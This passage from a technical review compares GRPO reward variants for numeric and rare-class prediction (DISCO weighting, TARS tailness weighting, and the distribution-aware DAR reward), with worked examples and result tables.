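Here p is the share of training prompts that come from the same domain, such as mathematics, and ε is a tiny constant. A domain with 75% of the prompts gets a weight of 0.85, and one with 8.3% gets 2.57. The smaller domain has a ninth as many prompts but only three times the weight, so the formula offsets only part of the imbalance. DISCO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, because dividing would cancel both weights.

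The researchers trained six small language models on 4,000 questions about film reviews, mathematics, general facts and school science, rewarding exact matches. They repeated the training so that each domain in turn supplied three quarters of the questions, and averaged accuracy over five tests. DISCO raised the average for Qwen3-0.6B from 36.5% with ordinary GRPO to 40.9%. It made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (65.0% and 64.9%), and the other four models gained between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

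The smaller gains are hard to attribute to the weights. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy was 46.2% with ordinary GRPO and 47.8% with DISCO, but Dr. GRPO, which drops the division without adding weights, reached 47.1%. The domain weight alone gave 45.9% and the difficulty weight alone 46.1%, so each seemed slightly harmful unless combined with the other. Differences of about a point may be noise.

For a counting model, the difficulty weight can give clips on which the common answer is badly wrong nearly as much influence as clips on which it is right, a useful property that the paper does not discuss. Suppose the model answers 10, 10, 10 and 14 to two clips, one with 30 repetitions and one with 10. Without division by the standard deviation, the linear percentage reward gives the 14 an advantage of +0.10 on the long clip and −0.30 on the short one. The difficulty weight changes these to +0.27 and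 −0.33. The formula requires positive rewards, so it would not work with negative absolute error.

Du and colleagues adapted DISCO to numeric labels by sorting them into bins and giving rarer bins more weight. They compared it with an unweighted pointwise reward on the tasks they used to test CCC-GRPO. The table gives average errors for the three-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Unweighted, all labels | Weighted, all labels | Unweighted, rare labels | Weighted, rare labels |
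|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (AgeDB), years | 5.85 | 5.95 | 7.58 | 6.75 |
| Age (IMDB-WIKI), years | 7.17 | 7.13 | 23.06 | 20.78 |
| Film rating, 0–100 | 7.42 | 7.53 | 21.14 | 20.61 |
| Bone age, months | 15.45 | 20.87 | 17.42 | 23.51 |

Across these four tasks and two model sizes, weighting lowered the error on rare labels in five of eight comparisons, but lowered the overall error in only one. On bone age it raised the error even on rare labels, and the larger model had the same problem (its overall error rose from 15.00 to 20.17 months). The weighted version also dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment can't show which change raised the error.

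### Weighting what the model gets wrong

A rare label does not need extra weight if the model already handles it well. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, combine rarity with the model's own error rate. Before reinforcement learning starts, they test the supervised model on its training images and calculate, for each class c,

tailness = ((average images per class / images of class c) × error rate on class c)^γ.

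They divide this by the median over all classes and multiply the normalised advantages by the result or 1, whichever is larger. Because the multiplication comes after the normalisation, the normalisation doesn't cancel the weight. At γ = 1, the rarity term exactly offsets how rarely an amplified class appears in training. They used γ = 1 for detecting objects and a gentler 0.75 for naming species.

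The table gives their results for naming squirrel species and for finding insect pests in photographs, averaged over three training runs. Rare classes have fewer than 20 training images. The squirrel figures are accuracy, and the pest figures are F1, which penalises both missed and false detections. Every version of GRPO started from the same supervised model.

| Training | Squirrels, rare | Squirrels, all | Pests, rare | Pests, all |
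|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 42.9 | 57.4 | 23.8 | 48.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 42.1 | 59.3 | 23.5 | 49.8 |
| GRPO, classes sampled equally | 52.4 | 62.0 | 31.2 | 49.6 |
| DISCO, adapted to classes | 43.7 | 60.5 | 26.3 | 48.2 |
| TARS | 48.4 | 62.7 | 27.7 | 50.7 |

Ordinary GRPO improved overall scores but not those for rare classes. Sampling every class equally gave the best rare-class scores in all four main data sets (only "some" in the paper's wording), and TARS gave the best overall scores in all four. Balancing only the supervised stage was not enough to protect rare classes. After supervised training with equal sampling, ordinary GRPO lowered accuracy on rare squirrels from 54.8% to 53.2%, while TARS raised it to 60.3%.

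These experiments show that correcting for imbalance can help under GRPO, but they provide little evidence about smooth rewards, because naming a common squirrel earns no reward when the photograph shows a rare one.

Weighting also leaves one constant answer that scores best, because for a model that ignores its input, doubling a label's weight has the same effect as doubling its frequency. If the weights fully offset frequency, the default answer should move to the middle of the label range, according to the voting argument. Weighting also can't restart a collapsed policy, since multiplying advantages of zero changes nothing. TARS avoided this problem partly because its starting model still gave varied answers. On the squirrel data, that model gave both right and wrong answers for 59% of the rare-class images.

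### Scoring a group of answers as one forecast

All of these methods judge each answer separately. Park and colleagues, a different team from the one behind TARS, proposed a reward for the group as a whole. Their Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR) treats the K numbers sampled for one input as a forecast of the range of likely values. It scores them with the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure of how well a forecast distribution fits the number that actually occurs. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the score is

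−(1/K) Σ |p_k − y| + (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |p_k − p_l|,

where p_k and p_l are sampled answers and y is the label. The distance term on the left penalises answers far from the label. The spread term on the right is half the average gap between two answers, counting every ordered pair, including each answer paired with itself. If every answer equals the label, both terms are zero, which is the best possible score.

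GRPO needs a separate reward for each answer, so DAR calculates the score of the whole group and subtracts the score of the group without that answer. The paper illustrates the method with predictions of 3, 4 and 8 for a label of 5. The calculation goes like this:

| Answers scored | Distance term | Spread term | Score | Credit for the missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 8 | −2.00 | 1.11 | −0.89 | |
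| 4, 8 | −2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.11 for 3 |
| 3, 8 | −2.50 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.36 for 4 |
| 3, 4 | −1.50 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 0.36 for 8 |

The answer 8 is the furthest from the label of 5 but gets as much credit as 4, because it is the only answer above the label. The 3 adds little beyond the 4. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages of 3, 4 and 8 are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. Under squared error they would be +0.20, +1.11 and −1.31, so training would make 8 much less likely. Keeping 8 helps when the final prediction averages several samples, since 3, 4 and 8 average exactly 5.

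### Results with the distribution-aware reward

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the running time of GPU kernels, the memory use of Python programs, and three properties of molecules. They sampled 12 answers per input during training and averaged 32 for each final prediction. They also tried a squared-error reward with a simple bonus for variance among the answers.

| Task and measure | Supervised | Squared error | Squared error + variance bonus | DAR |
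|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel latency, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Program memory, rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Hydration energy, error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.388 | 2.360 |
| Fat solubility, error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Water solubility, error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.871 |

DAR had the best result on every task, although its lead on water solubility was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that extra variety alone cannot explain the gains. The latency results support this, since the variance bonus did not help there. On hydration energy, however, the bonus achieved 86% of DAR's improvement over squared error.

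The forecasts' uncertainty was also better calibrated with DAR than with squared error. After the same correction to every method's spread, intervals meant to contain the label 90% of the time missed that target by an average of 42 percentage points with squared error and 3 with DAR across the five tasks.

Group size matters when using DAR on video. On kernel latency, DAR's rank correlation was 0.65 with eight answers per input and 0.59 with four, the group size in the counting study. The result with four was no better than that of squared error with 12. One likely reason is that small groups understate the spread of the underlying distribution, on average by a quarter with four answers and a twelfth with 12.

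In theory, the average score is highest when the forecast matches the true distribution of labels for that input. The paper proves that subtracting the score of the other answers does not bias the policy gradient, but the proof does not cover GRPO's later division by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division made probability forecasts overconfident even under a reward that should favour calibrated ones, so training may not reach DAR's theoretical optimum.

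### Spread within an input and across inputs

DAR rewards variety among answers to the same input, but a degenerate policy lacks variety across inputs. A policy can be nearly deterministic without being degenerate, as the memory task shows. After training with squared error, the model's answers to the same program had a standard deviation of only 0.002 bytes, but its predictions still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the labels.

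Conversely, a policy can produce varied groups and match the overall spread of the labels even though its answers contain no information about the input. If a policy learns nothing from its input, the true distribution it should match is that of the labels in the whole training set, so its best strategy under DAR's score, given large groups, is to draw answers at random from that distribution for every input. For videos labelled 6, 7, 10, 24 and 24, always answering 10 has an expected score of −7.00, while drawing at random from the five labels has an expected score of −4.24.

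Park and colleagues average the samples for their final predictions, which would make that policy's answers nearly constant again. The average of 32 random draws from the five labels is close to 14.2 for every video, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

DAR pushes harder than a pointwise reward against a single repeated number. Suppose a clip has 11 repetitions and the model answers 10, 10, 10 and 14. Under the linear percentage reward, the 14 is the worst answer and gets an advantage of −1.73. Under DAR, it gets a credit of 0.25, against 0.03 for each 10, so its advantage is +1.73. An uncommon answer can therefore become more frequent even on clips where the common answer is closer to the true count. But like CCC-GRPO, DAR cannot restart learning once a policy has collapsed completely.

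The varied groups give the model more chances to learn which answers suit which videos, and learning this would raise its score. If the model could classify each of the five videos by whether it showed fewer than ten repetitions, and drew only from the labels that fitted, its expected score would rise from −4.24 to −1.97. Whether a model learns to do this depends on what it can extract from the video. Park and colleagues tested DAR on code and molecules, with models that could already predict the labels fairly well after supervised training. They did not test it on a policy that had begun to ignore its input.
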